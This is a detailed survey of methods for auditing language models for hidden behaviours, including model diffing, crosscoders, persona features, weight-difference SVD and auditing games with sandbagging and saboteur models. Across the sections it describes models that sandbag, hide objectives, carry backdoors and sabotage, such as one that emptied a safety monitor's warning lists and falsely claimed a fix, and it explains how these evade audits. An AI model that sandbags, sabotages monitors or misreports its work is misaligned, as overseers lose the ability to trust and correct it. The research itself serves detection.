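Fine-tuning on a narrow subject can shift a model's activations even on text that has nothing to do with that subject. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, measured this shift in 33 model organisms with between one and 32 billion parameters. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 samples of web text and averaged the difference at the middle layer for each of the first five token positions:

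δⱼ = average over texts of (activation after fine-tuning − activation before) at position j

Averaging removes most of what depends on any one text, so δ is a constant shift that the fine-tuning added everywhere.

The logit lens turns δ into a list of words. Patchscope, a related tool that worked better here, uses a prompt that repeats each of several words after an arrow, so that the model is likely to repeat the next item too. The researchers replaced that item with a multiple of δ and recorded what the model wrote. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the results included "stocks" and "investments". They also steered the fine-tuned models with δ as the models answered ordinary requests. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a model trained to express a love of cats included a "cozy cat coffee" in its answer.

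The researchers tested whether these readouts help an auditor by giving them to an agent based on GPT-5. The agent could also send prompts to both versions of the model. Agents without the readouts received ordinary answers to the same requests. A grader scored each agent's description of the fine-tuning from 1 to 5.

| Agent's evidence | Prompts allowed | Broad subject correct (2 or more) | Details correct (4 or more) |
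|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The gap is large, but a score of 2 is a modest achievement. Twenty of the models had learned false facts from synthetic documents, including one that had learned that cakes should be baked at 450 degrees. An agent could score 2 by saying that this model's training was about baking, without discovering that the advice was wrong.

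Minder and colleagues suspected that the shift was a form of overfitting. When every training example is about baking, a model can lower its training error slightly by always giving baking-related text a higher probability. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned activation that lay along δ with the earlier model's value. The models then predicted their fine-tuning data worse, and two of the three tested predicted ordinary web text better.

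Mixing in other data weakened the shift. When the researchers added web text to 40,000 fine-tuning documents, even 4,000 samples made the trace much harder to read. With equal amounts of web text and fine-tuning documents, no agent averaged above 2. Mixing can also weaken the planted behaviour itself, as one Llama model learned the false facts less well. Still, the result suggests that fine-tuning on varied data may leave little for this method to find. In a separate test, broad chat training left almost no readable trace.

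### Crosscoders and false exclusives

An average difference describes one overall shift, whereas a fine-tuned model may have changed in hundreds of ways. A crosscoder, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2024, tries to list the changes separately. It is an SAE trained on two models at once. For each text, it computes one set of feature strengths f, but it keeps two directions for each feature:

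earlier activation ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

later activation ≈ b′ + f₁d′₁ + f₂d′₂ + …

If only the fine-tuned model uses a feature, d has no work to do, and training should shrink it to zero. Researchers therefore compare the lengths of the two directions:

exclusivity = ½ · (1 + (‖d′‖ − ‖d‖) ÷ max(‖d′‖, ‖d‖))

A value of 1 means the feature is exclusive to the later model, 0 means it is exclusive to the earlier one, and ½ means it is equally important to both.

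*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) showed that many of these features were wrongly identified as exclusive. The original crosscoder adds a penalty of f · (‖d‖ + ‖d′‖) for each feature, which causes two errors.

The crosscoder's penalty on length can erase a direction that the earlier model uses. Suppose a feature always has strength 1, and its true length is 1 in the later model and 0.15 in the earlier one. With a penalty of 0.4 per unit of length, the best length is the true length minus 0.2, or zero if that is negative. The crosscoder therefore gives the feature a length of 0.8 in the later model and 0 in the earlier one, which makes a concept shared by both models look new.

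The penalty also doesn't discourage splitting a shared concept in two. One shared feature incurs a penalty of f · (‖d‖ + ‖d′‖). Two features, each exclusive to one model, incur f · ‖d‖ and f · ‖d′‖, which add up to the same total. The researchers found such pairs, with a cosine similarity of 1 between the two supposedly exclusive directions.

Their repair was to use BatchTopK, which limits the number of active features instead of penalising length. Splitting a concept then takes up two places where one would do. To check the results, they measured how well each supposedly new feature helped rebuild the earlier model's activations:

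β = the multiplier that minimises the sum of ‖β · f · d′ − h‖² over many texts

One test of whether a feature is exclusive to the later model is to calculate β with each model's activations as h, then divide the earlier model's value by the later model's. A ratio near 0 means that the feature is exclusive to the later model, and a ratio near 1 means that both models have it equally. In a comparison of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, the original crosscoder labelled 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat model, and most of them failed a version of this test. Most of the features that the BatchTopK crosscoder labelled as exclusive passed.

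The surviving features also affected behaviour. Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest exclusivity, added some of them to the base model's activations, and ran the result through the rest of the chat model. Near the start of an answer, the more exclusive half of the features closed 50% of the gap between the two models' predictions, and the other half closed 6%. One feature was much more active on "When were you scared?" than on "When are people scared?", and another responded to false statements by the user. About 40% were active mainly on the markers that structure a chat, where the Haiku model's reward-model features also appeared.

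For an audit, the crosscoder's main weakness is that it fails to reconstruct part of the activations. Over whole answers, that missing part accounted for at least as much of the change in behaviour as the part it captured. The missing part could easily contain a rare mechanism, because crosscoders, like SAEs, minimise average error. A crosscoder also can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active in new situations.

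### Persona features and emergent misalignment

Features that a model had before fine-tuning, but that became active in new situations afterward, turned out to be central to emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model malicious in general. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on incorrect car maintenance advice. When a user then asked for quick ways to make money, the model suggested robbing a bank.

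The researchers used OpenAI's 2.1-million-feature SAE of the base model. They ran GPT-4o on 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning and ranked the features by how much their average activation had increased. They kept the top 1,000, steered the original model with each, and selected the ten that caused the most misalignment without making more than a tenth of its answers incoherent. Subtracting these features made misaligned models behave better.

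The strongest feature, which the researchers called the "toxic persona", is most active in ordinary text on quotations from morally questionable characters. Several other features concern sarcasm. The researchers think the original training teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens its tendency to imitate characters who would give such advice. This would explain why the effect spreads from cars to bank robbery.

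The toxic persona feature also became more active before the misalignment test detected a problem. Wang and colleagues trained models on mixtures of good and bad examples. When only 5% of the examples were bad, the feature was noticeably more active, but the models still scored 0% on the test. Misalignment first appeared with 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. The feature was also more active in a model trained to cheat on programming tasks, which scored 0% on the same test but had become more deceptive in other ways.

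This is strong evidence that a model's internals can reveal a problem before a standard behavioural test does, but by then the researchers already knew which feature to watch. To find it, they had needed prompts that brought out the misbehaviour. When they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. An auditor could read 100 feature descriptions, but would need the training data to produce that list. The researchers call this a relatively straightforward audit because they knew the behaviour in advance, could reproduce it easily and compared models before and after a short, narrow round of training.

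Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found a similar pattern in four open-weight models. Steering with individual features caused as many as 62% of an aligned model's answers to be misaligned, and could bring misaligned models close to their original rates of misalignment. Fine-tuning had also suppressed features related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant. An auditor who ranks features only by how much they increased would miss these decreases.

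### Subtracting what other models share

A reference feature atlas compares the target with several other models instead of its own earlier version. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, trained one dictionary of 65,536 features on four chat models from different developers. To add a new target, they keep the dictionary fixed and fit only a linear map D from its feature strengths z to the target's activations h. What remains is

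r = h − Dz

They then train a second, smaller SAE on r. Common features, such as those for grammar or polite phrasing, should already be in Dz, so the second SAE can represent what is specific to the target.

The researchers tested this on versions of Mistral and Qwen with three planted objectives: promoting an invented dessert called Lunaria Mousse, defending Ptolemy's epicycles, and advocating the Flying Spaghetti Monster. For each objective, they ranked the features by how much their activity differed between answers that showed the objective and ordinary answers. The table gives results for Mistral, on which they also trained an ordinary SAE and a crosscoder. The second column covers the top six features from each method.

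| Dictionary | Times more active on answers showing the objective | Average rank of the best matching feature |
|---|---|---|
| SAE on the target alone | 4.9 to 18.8 | 12 |
| Crosscoder with Llama | 7.9 to 23.9 | 9 |
| Second dictionary of the atlas | 5.2 to 21.8 | 1 |

The ratios are about the same for all three methods, so the atlas features were no more sharply tuned than the others. The atlas's advantage was that an auditor would see the right feature first instead of ninth or twelfth. Steering against the six most distinctive atlas features reduced the planted behaviour from 100% of answers to none in both models, and control answers did not start showing it. The steering had to be strong, because a setting one eighth weaker left the behaviour in 59% of answers. Strong steering could also make the answers generic, so Wu and Che present this as a diagnostic test rather than a repair.

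An auditor would find these conditions hard to reproduce. The second dictionary was trained on a few hundred answers, many of which openly showed the planted objective, and the ranking required knowing which answers did. Anyone with those answers could read them and see that the model keeps recommending Lunaria Mousse. The SAE and crosscoder were trained on 400 million tokens, presumably mostly ordinary text, which may explain part of the difference in rank. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the atlas can isolate a known behaviour than that it can find an unknown one.

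### The dominant direction of the weight change

Comparing weights avoids the need for a text that activates the mechanism. All the AuditBench models, with their 14 hidden behaviours, come from a cheap form of fine-tuning called LoRA. It leaves each original weight matrix W alone and adds the product of two much narrower matrices. *SVD on weight differences for model auditing* breaks this change, ΔW, into separate directions with singular value decomposition:

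ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term responds to inputs along v and writes to the output along u with strength σ. The terms are ordered from strongest to weakest. In the AuditBench model that the post examines most closely, one term usually dominated. The stable rank, which measures this, is the sum of all the σ² divided by the largest σ², and it was mostly between 1 and 2.

The post's hypothesis is that the strongest term holds the hidden behaviour and the weaker ones hold the later training not to confess. If so, keeping only the strongest term should produce a model that has the behaviour but no longer conceals it. To test this, the investigators truncated every matrix in this way and asked each model 15 general questions about its oddities. GPT-5 read the answers and made ten guesses.

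Before truncation, the model that praises Anthropic researchers reported only that it hedged too much. After truncation, it reported that it might be too agreeable with people who claimed certain professional affiliations.

The method succeeded in 85% to 98% of runs when the behavior was planted using synthetic documents, but in only 18% to 38% when it was planted using transcripts. The best black-box tool in AuditBench averaged 58% across all models, but it was tested with a weaker investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5. The post also plots weights from an adapter for a Qwen version of the benchmark, so the figures may not be comparable with the Llama results.

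One likely reason for the split is that a model trained only on demonstrations may never have learned to describe its behaviour, and so has little to confess. This fits the lower confession rates that Sheshadri and colleagues found in transcript-trained models. According to the post, transcript training also produced less concentrated weight changes, which could make the behaviour harder to separate from the concealment. Nobody has shown directly that the first term contains the behaviour, and there is no strong theoretical reason to expect training to separate the two so neatly.

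Truncation did worse when the model had several hidden behaviours. On a model trained to exploit the 52 invented reward-model biases, the investigator identified none of them from the first term alone. With three terms, it identified three biases and began to suspect that reward models were involved. An auditor who doesn't know how many behaviours a model has would have to try several cut-offs.

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, turn the dominant directions into words instead of questioning a truncated model. They planted backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B and scored each method by how high it ranked a word naming the hidden behaviour. With a refined version of the Jacobian lens, the weight comparison ranked such a word in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. Comparing activations or outputs works only if the backdoor leaves some trace in ordinary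 text. For every method, at least one attempt to hide a backdoor from it succeeded.

The researchers chose the target word in advance, so these ranks measure how good a starting point each method offers, not how often an auditor would succeed. They also trained control models on the same prompts with normal answers. A version of the weight comparison that looks for triggers ranked the trigger as highly in a control as in the backdoored model. The high rank showed that the model had learned to recognise the trigger, whether or not the trigger caused any hidden behaviour.

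A developer can also use the dominant directions to monitor a model. *Weight diff SVD for LLM monitoring* reports near-perfect detection of backdoor use by checking how closely the model's activations align with these directions on each input. The method requires no examples of the trigger.

### Differences in predicted words

Fine-tuning can make a word a thousand times more likely and still leave it too unlikely to appear in an answer. The model's scores for possible next tokens can therefore contain evidence of fine-tuning that is missing from its text. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the earlier model's score for each token from the later model's. It lists the 100 tokens whose scores rose most at each of the first 30 positions in 1,000 ordinary texts, then counts which tokens appear most often in the resulting 30,000 lists.

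This simple count found more relevant words than activation differences did at every tested ratio of web text to fine-tuning data, including two to one, where activation differences had largely stopped working. It also led the agent to write better descriptions. The method needs no weights or activations, but it needs both models' scores for the whole vocabulary.

On the Llama replica with 52 biases, one pass produced tokens related to at least a third of them, including "chocolate", "Kotlin", "decimal" and "atomic". The researchers had the list of biases when they made these matches, and some are loose. For example, they matched "Tech" to a bias for urging users to follow technological progress. An auditor without the list would have some good leads for questioning the model. The most frequent token was "AI", which is related to the biases' common theme, reward models, but is far too general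 to identify it.

The choice of text still matters for behaviours that depend on context. For example, one of the biases is that reward models prefer Spanish answers containing a colour word, and tokens for colours appeared when Kocher and colleagues used Spanish or multilingual text.

Adversarial decoding uses the same differences to change what the model writes. In the simplest form of this idea, the next token comes from the amplified scores

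s + α · (s − s₀)

where s is the fine-tuned model's score, s₀ is the reference model's, and α sets the strength. Suppose a revealing word trails the most likely word by 4 points in the fine-tuned model and by 6 in the reference. With α = 3, the gap becomes 4 + 3 × (4 − 6) = −2, and the revealing word moves ahead. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports that adversarial decoding matches the performance of rank truncation on AuditBench. On this benchmark, then, an auditor with access to the token scores could do about as well as one with the weights.

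### A language model that compares answers

The comparison that takes the fewest resources uses only the text that the two models write. In Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues' *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), both models answer the same 1,000 prompts from real users. A language model lists the differences between each pair of answers, a program groups similar differences, and the language model summarises each group as a hypothesis, such as "the new version uses more tables". A judge then checks the hypotheses on 500 other prompts.

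The researchers compared this language-model method with one that passes the answers through an SAE. The two methods were about equally accurate and produced about equally interesting findings, but the language model described behaviour at a more useful level. For two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the researchers found with the language model that one version used more tables to organise information, and with the SAE that it used more pipe and hyphen characters. For a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, they found the harmful advice with both methods. The hypothesis about harmful advice applied to only 3.4% of answers but identified the right model every time, so comparing text can find fairly rare behaviour if it occurs at all.

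The SAE belonged to a separate model that read the finished answers, so neither method had any information from inside the models being compared. The result therefore does not show that examining the target model's internals is useless. But it does mean that an SAE-based comparison needs to outperform a language model given the same answers before anyone credits the SAE's features for the findings.

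*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that the SAE method produced valid hypotheses more often than language-model baselines when comparing many models at once. The method used 3.5 million tokens, while the baselines used more than 25 million. With only two models, the usual case in an audit, it did about as well as the baselines or slightly worse.

An agent can also choose its own prompts for a comparison. *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* reports that agents with access to two models did better than agents auditing one model when the change in behaviour was subtle. When the model had been trained to keep a secret, the agents comparing two models found differences from the original but not the intended behaviour. The post attributes this to the model organism. Alternatively, side effects of fine-tuning may have been easier to notice than the secret,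 as happened in one of Kempf and colleagues' tests.

### When internals add something

That test used the Gemma model that secretly assumes its user is a woman. Both text-based methods correctly found that the fine-tuned model wrote shorter and less detailed answers, but neither found the assumption, because the model never expressed it in the collected answers. Few of the prompts gave it a reason to.

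In the secret-keeping experiments, an SAE had usually revealed this secret, but the auditor knew to look for gender, and prefilling worked even better. The missed assumption is therefore a reason to use better prompts as well as internal access.

Much of the large advantage of activation differences over chatting may have come from comparing the two models over thousands of texts rather than from using their internals. The chat-only agents could question both models, but they had no systematic comparison of token scores, and Kocher and colleagues later got better results from those scores than from activations.

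Examining internals has a clearer advantage when a change does not appear in the outputs an auditor can collect. The toxic persona feature rose while misalignment scores were still zero, although nobody has checked whether token scores would have revealed the change as early. Comparing weights can detect a backdoor that has almost no visible effect on ordinary text. Steering can also test whether a feature causes a behaviour, which comparing answers cannot do.

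An audit can reasonably start by comparing the two models' answers, then their token scores, and move on to weights and features if those steps find nothing or leave the cause unclear. Comparing answers is worthwhile even with full access to the models, because it quickly identifies differences that would otherwise take up space in a list of changed features.

### When there is no clean earlier version

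An earlier version of the model can sometimes replace the one from just before fine-tuning. Minder and colleagues compared fine-tuned chat models with the base models from before chat training, so the differences also included the effects of chat training. The agent identified the planted false facts about as well as it had with the exact pre-fine-tuning version. This worked because the narrow fine-tuning left a much stronger trace than chat training did. The effects of chat training might have hidden a subtler change.

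*Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (2026) found a similar tolerance for an imperfect reference when looking for models with weights edited to remove refusals. With the correct earlier version as the reference, the edit's dominant direction accounted for all of the weight change. With the base model, the share fell to 77%, which was still enough to detect the edit. But the audit depends on a trustworthy reference, because if both versions contain the same tampering, subtracting one from the other removes the evidence. Introspection adapters had the same weakness.

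Some methods don't need an earlier version. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports that adversarial decoding also works with a reference model given a safety prompt. A feature atlas uses models from other developers, but these have less in common with the target than its earlier version would. When Wu and Che replaced Qwen's activations with the atlas's reconstruction, Qwen's predictions changed about seven times as much if the atlas had excluded Qwen as if it had included it. An auditor would have to find a planted mechanism among the ordinary differences between models, and would miss any mechanism that every model in the atlas shares.

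A mechanism that developed during the original training is even harder to find this way, because no finished model exists from before it appeared. The developer may have saved partly trained versions, but comparing the final model with one of these would also show much else that the model learned in between. Outsiders usually have only the versions the developer released.

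## Audits that include innocent models

Any two versions of a model differ in many harmless ways, so an auditor needs to know how often a method that flags guilty models also flags innocent ones. Most tests with planted behaviours, including AuditBench, can't measure this, because every model in them is guilty. Taylor and Bloom, in *Auditing games for sandbagging paper*, point out that the Haiku game had no innocent models either. An earlier study, Poser, included some, but its investigators knew which models were innocent.

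### What a flag is worth

Suppose 1 model in 100 has a hidden objective, and a tool catches 90% of these and flags 10% of the rest. Out of 10,000 models, 100 are guilty and the tool flags 90 of them. It also flags 990 of the 9,900 innocent ones. Only 90 of the 1,080 flagged models are guilty, or 1 in 12. In general,

odds of guilt after a flag = odds before × (share of guilty models flagged ÷ share of innocent models flagged)

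which here gives 1:99 × 9 = 1:11.

Such a tool is still useful for deciding where to look next, and a model it doesn't flag has about a 1 in 890 chance of being guilty. But a developer who held back every flagged model would hold back 11 innocent ones for each guilty one. If a second tool with the same rates also flagged a model that the first had flagged, the chance of guilt would rise to 45%, provided the two tools' errors are independent.

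A single flag would be more likely right than wrong only if the false-alarm rate were below about 0.9%. To establish that with 95% confidence, researchers would need to test about 330 innocent models without a false alarm. Microsoft's backdoor scanner raised no false alarms, but it was tested on 13 innocent models.

One real test comes close to a 90% catch rate with 10% false alarms. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) describes a black-box check for sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming in an evaluation. The check measures how unusual a model's pattern of answers is, and its threshold flags the most unusual 10% of 171 genuine models. It caught 28 of 31 runs with targeted sandbagging but only 11 of 31 with uniform sandbagging, perhaps because a model that does uniformly worse looks like an ordinary weaker model. If 1 model in 100 sandbagged uniformly, only about 1 in 29 flagged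 models would be sandbagging.

### The sandbagging game

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an auditing game run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. One team prepared five models, and another team of three or four people had to identify which were sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose. Two of the five sandbagged by answering like a weaker model unless the prompt contained a particular cue. The other three were innocent, but two of them had harmless oddities meant to attract suspicion, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages partway through an answer.

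The investigators had the models' weights and the models' scores on tests of reasoning, coding, hacking, science and tic-tac-toe. They could compare each suspect with a small model they knew to be innocent, but not with the other suspects. They first spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and probing activations. They then had another 80 person-hours, when they could also fine-tune the models. The table shows how likely they thought each model was to be sandbagging.

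| Model | Truth | Before fine-tuning was allowed | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags on the hacking test | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Innocent | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Innocent | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Innocent | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, the investigators flagged four models, only one of which was guilty, and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". In the second, they got two of the five right, slightly worse than a coin toss. They may have overstated their confidence because, to win, they had to give every guilty model at least a 90% probability of guilt and every innocent one at most 50%. Even so, at most one in three of the models they flagged was guilty, compared with two in five of the whole group.

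Black-box methods led to most of the false flags. Yew was a copy of the trusted comparison model with extra layers that only made it look bigger. The investigators expected more of a bigger model, so they grew suspicious when it repeated commands that had already failed. An AI agent reading Baobab's transcripts noted that its accuracy was 49.9% and suggested that it was aiming for 50%. The investigators also tried various system prompts, including Bible verses, on the theory that an irrelevant prompt should help only a model that is holding back. With these prompts, Yew improved more than Cedar did. Prompting did raise Oak's score on the hacking test by 8 points, which led to the one correct flag.

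Probes on the models' activations did better. The investigators trained them on true and false statements that each model made while playing an honest or a dishonest character. Cedar's scores were high on many of the tests, at both layers the investigators checked, and no other model showed such a consistent rise. The investigators didn't trust the probes enough to act on this, and they had some reason not to. Double negatives triggered the probes in Baobab and Oak, and nobody found a way to subtract the effect. Maple's scores looked high against a baseline of a few ordinary conversations, but not against the larger and more varied set that the researchers used later.

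The oddities also undermine the assumption that two tools make unrelated mistakes. They misled both the transcript readers and the probes, so both methods could flag an innocent model for the same reason.

Further training was the most effective method. The investigators fine-tuned a model on one correct solution written by a Claude model, then measured how much its score rose. They caught Cedar because it improved sharply on the tests where it had been sandbagging. They ran out of time to try this on the hacking test, where Oak would have gained about 35 points. Much of that gain would probably have been ordinary learning, since Oak's cue restored only 13 points. Innocent models can also learn from an example. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, and the trusted comparison model gained 10 on some of the reasoning tasks.

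Removing sandbagging was therefore easier than detecting it. A developer who only wants to know what a model can do could train every suspect model on a correct example and test it again, without determining which ones were sandbagging. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* argues that detection still matters, because a model that sandbags may be deceptive in other ways. It also notes that probing and training need more access than outside evaluators often get.

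After the game, Taylor and colleagues applied ready-made SAEs to the two guilty models. Some of the strongest features concerned programming errors, hedging and refusal, which seems incriminating. But on the same tests, the strongest feature in the original Llama 3.3 70B was for explaining why it can't fulfil an unethical request, although it had refused nothing. An investigator who found that feature in a suspect model could easily have taken it for evidence of sandbagging. The researchers remain divided on whether SAEs would have helped.

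The number of false alarms depends heavily on which innocent models are in the test. In an easier trial game, whose innocent models had no planted oddities, the investigators cleared all three. They also caught one of the two sandbaggers from its transcripts and became moderately suspicious of the other. The final game may therefore overstate how often an auditor would wrongly suspect an ordinary innocent model. However, the investigators were 95% sure that Yew was guilty, even though it had no planted oddity. Ten models and one team of investigators are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate.

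Shenoy and colleagues later tried introspection adapters on Cedar and Oak, using one trained partly on other sandbagging models. It described some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of answers for Cedar and Oak, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models, which have other hidden behaviours but don't sandbag. The difference is a real signal, but one answer describing sandbagging only about doubles the odds that a model is sandbagging. Averaging over many answers would help only if the rate of false reports varies little between innocent models.

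### The same denial, true and false

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested lie detectors on 13 models they had trained to have hidden behaviours. They asked each model about behaviours it had and others it lacked, because a true denial can use the same words as a lie and a detector may wrongly flag it. They scored the detectors by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, and is 0.5 at chance. Detectors that used activations or token probabilities had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85 on ordinary models told to lie, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on the trained ones. A judge that read the models' written reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had used that reasoning to confirm what the models believed.

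Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, got much better results from more complex probes trained on up to 152,980 transcripts. They tested eight models with hidden goals, seven of them from the earlier study. The AUC was between 90.4% and 99.7% on five of them, but only 63% on a model that underperforms in maths. The best result was on a model that secretly steered business customers towards a fictional cloud provider. The probe caught 94% of its false denials and wrongly flagged 2% of its honest ones. At those rates, if 1 model in 100 were guilty, about one in three flagged models would be guilty.

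That figure applies when the auditor already knows which goal to ask about. An auditor who asked an innocent model about 100 possible goals would get two false alarms on average. The researchers also left out ambiguous cases, keeping only lies that a monitor could recognise from the model's reasoning and honest denials that the monitor cleared.

The same model behaved normally with users on the free tier, and the probe caught 2% of its denials to them. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not believe it has the goal in that setting. A simpler method is to ask the model whether it answered truthfully and compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no". This did about as well as the probes overall, with a median AUC over the eight models of 91.3%, against 90.8% for the main probe.

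### Saboteurs that did not hide

The most successful audit that included innocent models relied on the models' behaviour rather than on interpretability tools. In Anthropic's test of January 2026, Treutlein and colleagues asked a human auditor to tell three saboteurs from two benign models. The auditor read conversations that an automated program had held with each model, including some of the models' written reasoning. The researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing from an audit.

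The auditor correctly identified all five models within the two hours allowed, putting the chance of being a saboteur above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model. Some of the evidence was blatant. When asked to repair a crashing program that monitors AI outputs for danger, one saboteur emptied the program's lists of warning signs and reported that it had fixed the problem.

The automated report and the average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs, because the evidence against the other two was in single transcripts and didn't show in the averages. If an auditor had instead used the released Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the baseline and flagged every model with a higher average, they would have flagged all five, including the two benign ones.

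Reading the worst transcripts can cause false alarms, because a search through about 2,100 transcripts will turn up bad behavior in many innocent models. One of the benign models, acting as a monitor, gave a clearly false and misleading report. The auditor looked for more examples from that model and could not substantiate any, but found several for every saboteur. Requiring repeated evidence sensibly guards against overreacting to one bad transcript, though it would also cause the auditor to miss a saboteur that acts only once.

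Clearing two benign models is weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate, which could still be as high as 78% (the upper 95% confidence limit). The result also does not carry over to sandbagging. Treutlein and colleagues expect that auditors would have to study averages over many tasks to detect subtle underperformance, because each failure would look like an honest mistake. They have not seen their automated agents do this effectively.

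### Choosing between two similar models

Differential auditing avoids having to choose a threshold. In *Who's the Evil Twin?*, Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues (2025) gave investigators pairs of similar models and told them that one model in each pair had an undesired behaviour. The 2026 programme of ICML, a machine-learning conference, lists the study as *Differential Auditing for Undesired Behavior*.

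In the first round, the models classified small photographs. For one model in each pair, the researchers had added a red triangle to 20% of the training images and labelled those images "truck". The two models' accuracy on clean images differed by 0.4% on average, but the tampered model classified images with the triangle as "truck" about 90% of the time.

| Method | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Adding random noise to images | 58% |
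| Comparing activations with a crosscoder | 9 of 15 |
| Integrated gradients, which estimate each pixel's influence | 11 of 15 |
| Adversarial images | 82% |
| Adversarial images, with a hint about trucks | 100% |

Random guessing would get 9 or more of 15 right about 30% of the time, so the crosscoder result is no evidence that the method works. It would get 11 or more right about 6% of the time. The adversarial method changes every pixel x slightly in the direction that most increases the model's error L:

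x′ = x + ε · sign(∂L ÷ ∂x)

The investigators then compared how badly the two models did on the altered images. This requires the weights, but not an understanding of how the model works. The investigators could tell from the comparison which model had been tampered with, but they didn't recover the triangle, so they still didn't know what would trigger the behaviour.

A forced choice is much easier than an ordinary audit, because half of the models are guilty and the auditor only has to say which of two looks worse. Suppose the 82% method gave each model a score, and the scores of guilty and innocent models followed bell curves of equal width. A threshold that flagged 10% of innocent models would catch only about half of the guilty ones. If 1 model in 100 were guilty, about 1 in 21 flagged models would be guilty.

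The investigators had less success with language models. In one pair, the researchers had tampered with one model by training it to claim that incurable diseases have cures. The investigators identified the tampered model by its extra fine-tuning modules, but these didn't reveal what it had learned. After a hint to ask for stories about people with cancer, they noticed that its stories were more likely to end happily. A crosscoder produced only weak evidence. In another pair, one model promoted a brand of detergent. Conversations about laundry revealed this, but gradients, probes and a crosscoder showed nothing useful.

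None of these pairs let the investigators answer "neither". *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* proposes a control that allows such an answer, in which an agent compares two identical models and should report no difference. Any difference it reports is a false alarm, and researchers can repeat the test as often as they like without building an innocent model.

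## Whether planted behaviours are easier to find than real ones

Researchers planted the misbehaviour in these audited models through training, usually a short burst on one subject. That training may leave a strong, artificial trace in a model's activations. A tool that finds a planted behaviour might only be detecting this trace, in which case its success would overstate how well it finds behaviours that nobody planted.

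### The objection

Cloud and Slocum (2025) described the problem in *narrow finetuning is different*. Training a model on a single subject, rather than on the broad mixtures of text and tasks that commercial developers use, may make it represent that subject all the time, even when it is irrelevant to the conversation. Slocum noticed this while planting false facts in models to make test cases for audits. The models brought up the facts in loosely related conversations, and an informal check with the logit lens suggested that they were always representing them.

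That check led to the experiments in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. Narrow fine-tuning left a readable trace, fine-tuning on a somewhat broader subject left a fainter one, and ordinary chat training left almost none. Cywiński and colleagues had a similar problem with their first Taboo models, which were too easy to read with white-box tools.

Cloud and Slocum also give two reasons to doubt the objection. The last stages of training a commercial model are much narrower than the first, so they may leave traces too. A model that schemes against its developers might also be preoccupied with its scheme in unrelated conversations, in which case a strong trace would be realistic. This idea and the assumption that real misbehaviour would leave only a faint trace are both speculative.

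Francis Rhys Ward's *Three types of model organism* (2026) classifies AuditBench as a worst-case test. People who use such tests hope that planted behaviours are harder to catch than real ones, so that a tool that catches the planted ones can be trusted to catch real ones. If planted behaviours are easier to catch, a tool's failure is more informative than its success, because a tool that misses an easy target will probably miss a harder one.

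### One quirk planted in seven ways

Szablewski and colleagues tested the objection by planting the same quirk in several ways and comparing how well tools found each version. They planted three harmless quirks in two open models with about a billion parameters each, OLMo2-1B and Gemma 3 1B. One group of the resulting models treats eight false facts about baking as true, such as that cakes need a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract. Another favours Italian dishes when a user asks about food, and the third mentions submarines in military discussions.

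Four of the seven training methods were familiar ones: synthetic documents or example conversations, each with or without an equal amount of unrelated data. The other three used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt. For each pair, DPO minimises

loss = −log σ(β · [m(chosen) − m(rejected)]), where m(y) = log(probability of y now ÷ probability of y before training)

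Here σ is a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant. The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers. If they differ only in that one mentions submarines, most of what they share cancels out, so training does less to teach the model their subject or style.

The researchers used DPO to train finished models, with and without unrelated data mixed in. They also tried a more realistic method, which they call integrated DPO. OLMo's developers have published its training data, so the researchers could repeat its original preference training, which used 378,301 pairs, with less than 2.5% of the pairs altered or added. The model therefore picked up the quirk alongside everything else it learned at that stage. To plant the submarine quirk in OLMo this way, they used about 7,000 submarine pairs, compared with 368 when they trained a finished model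 on submarine pairs alone.

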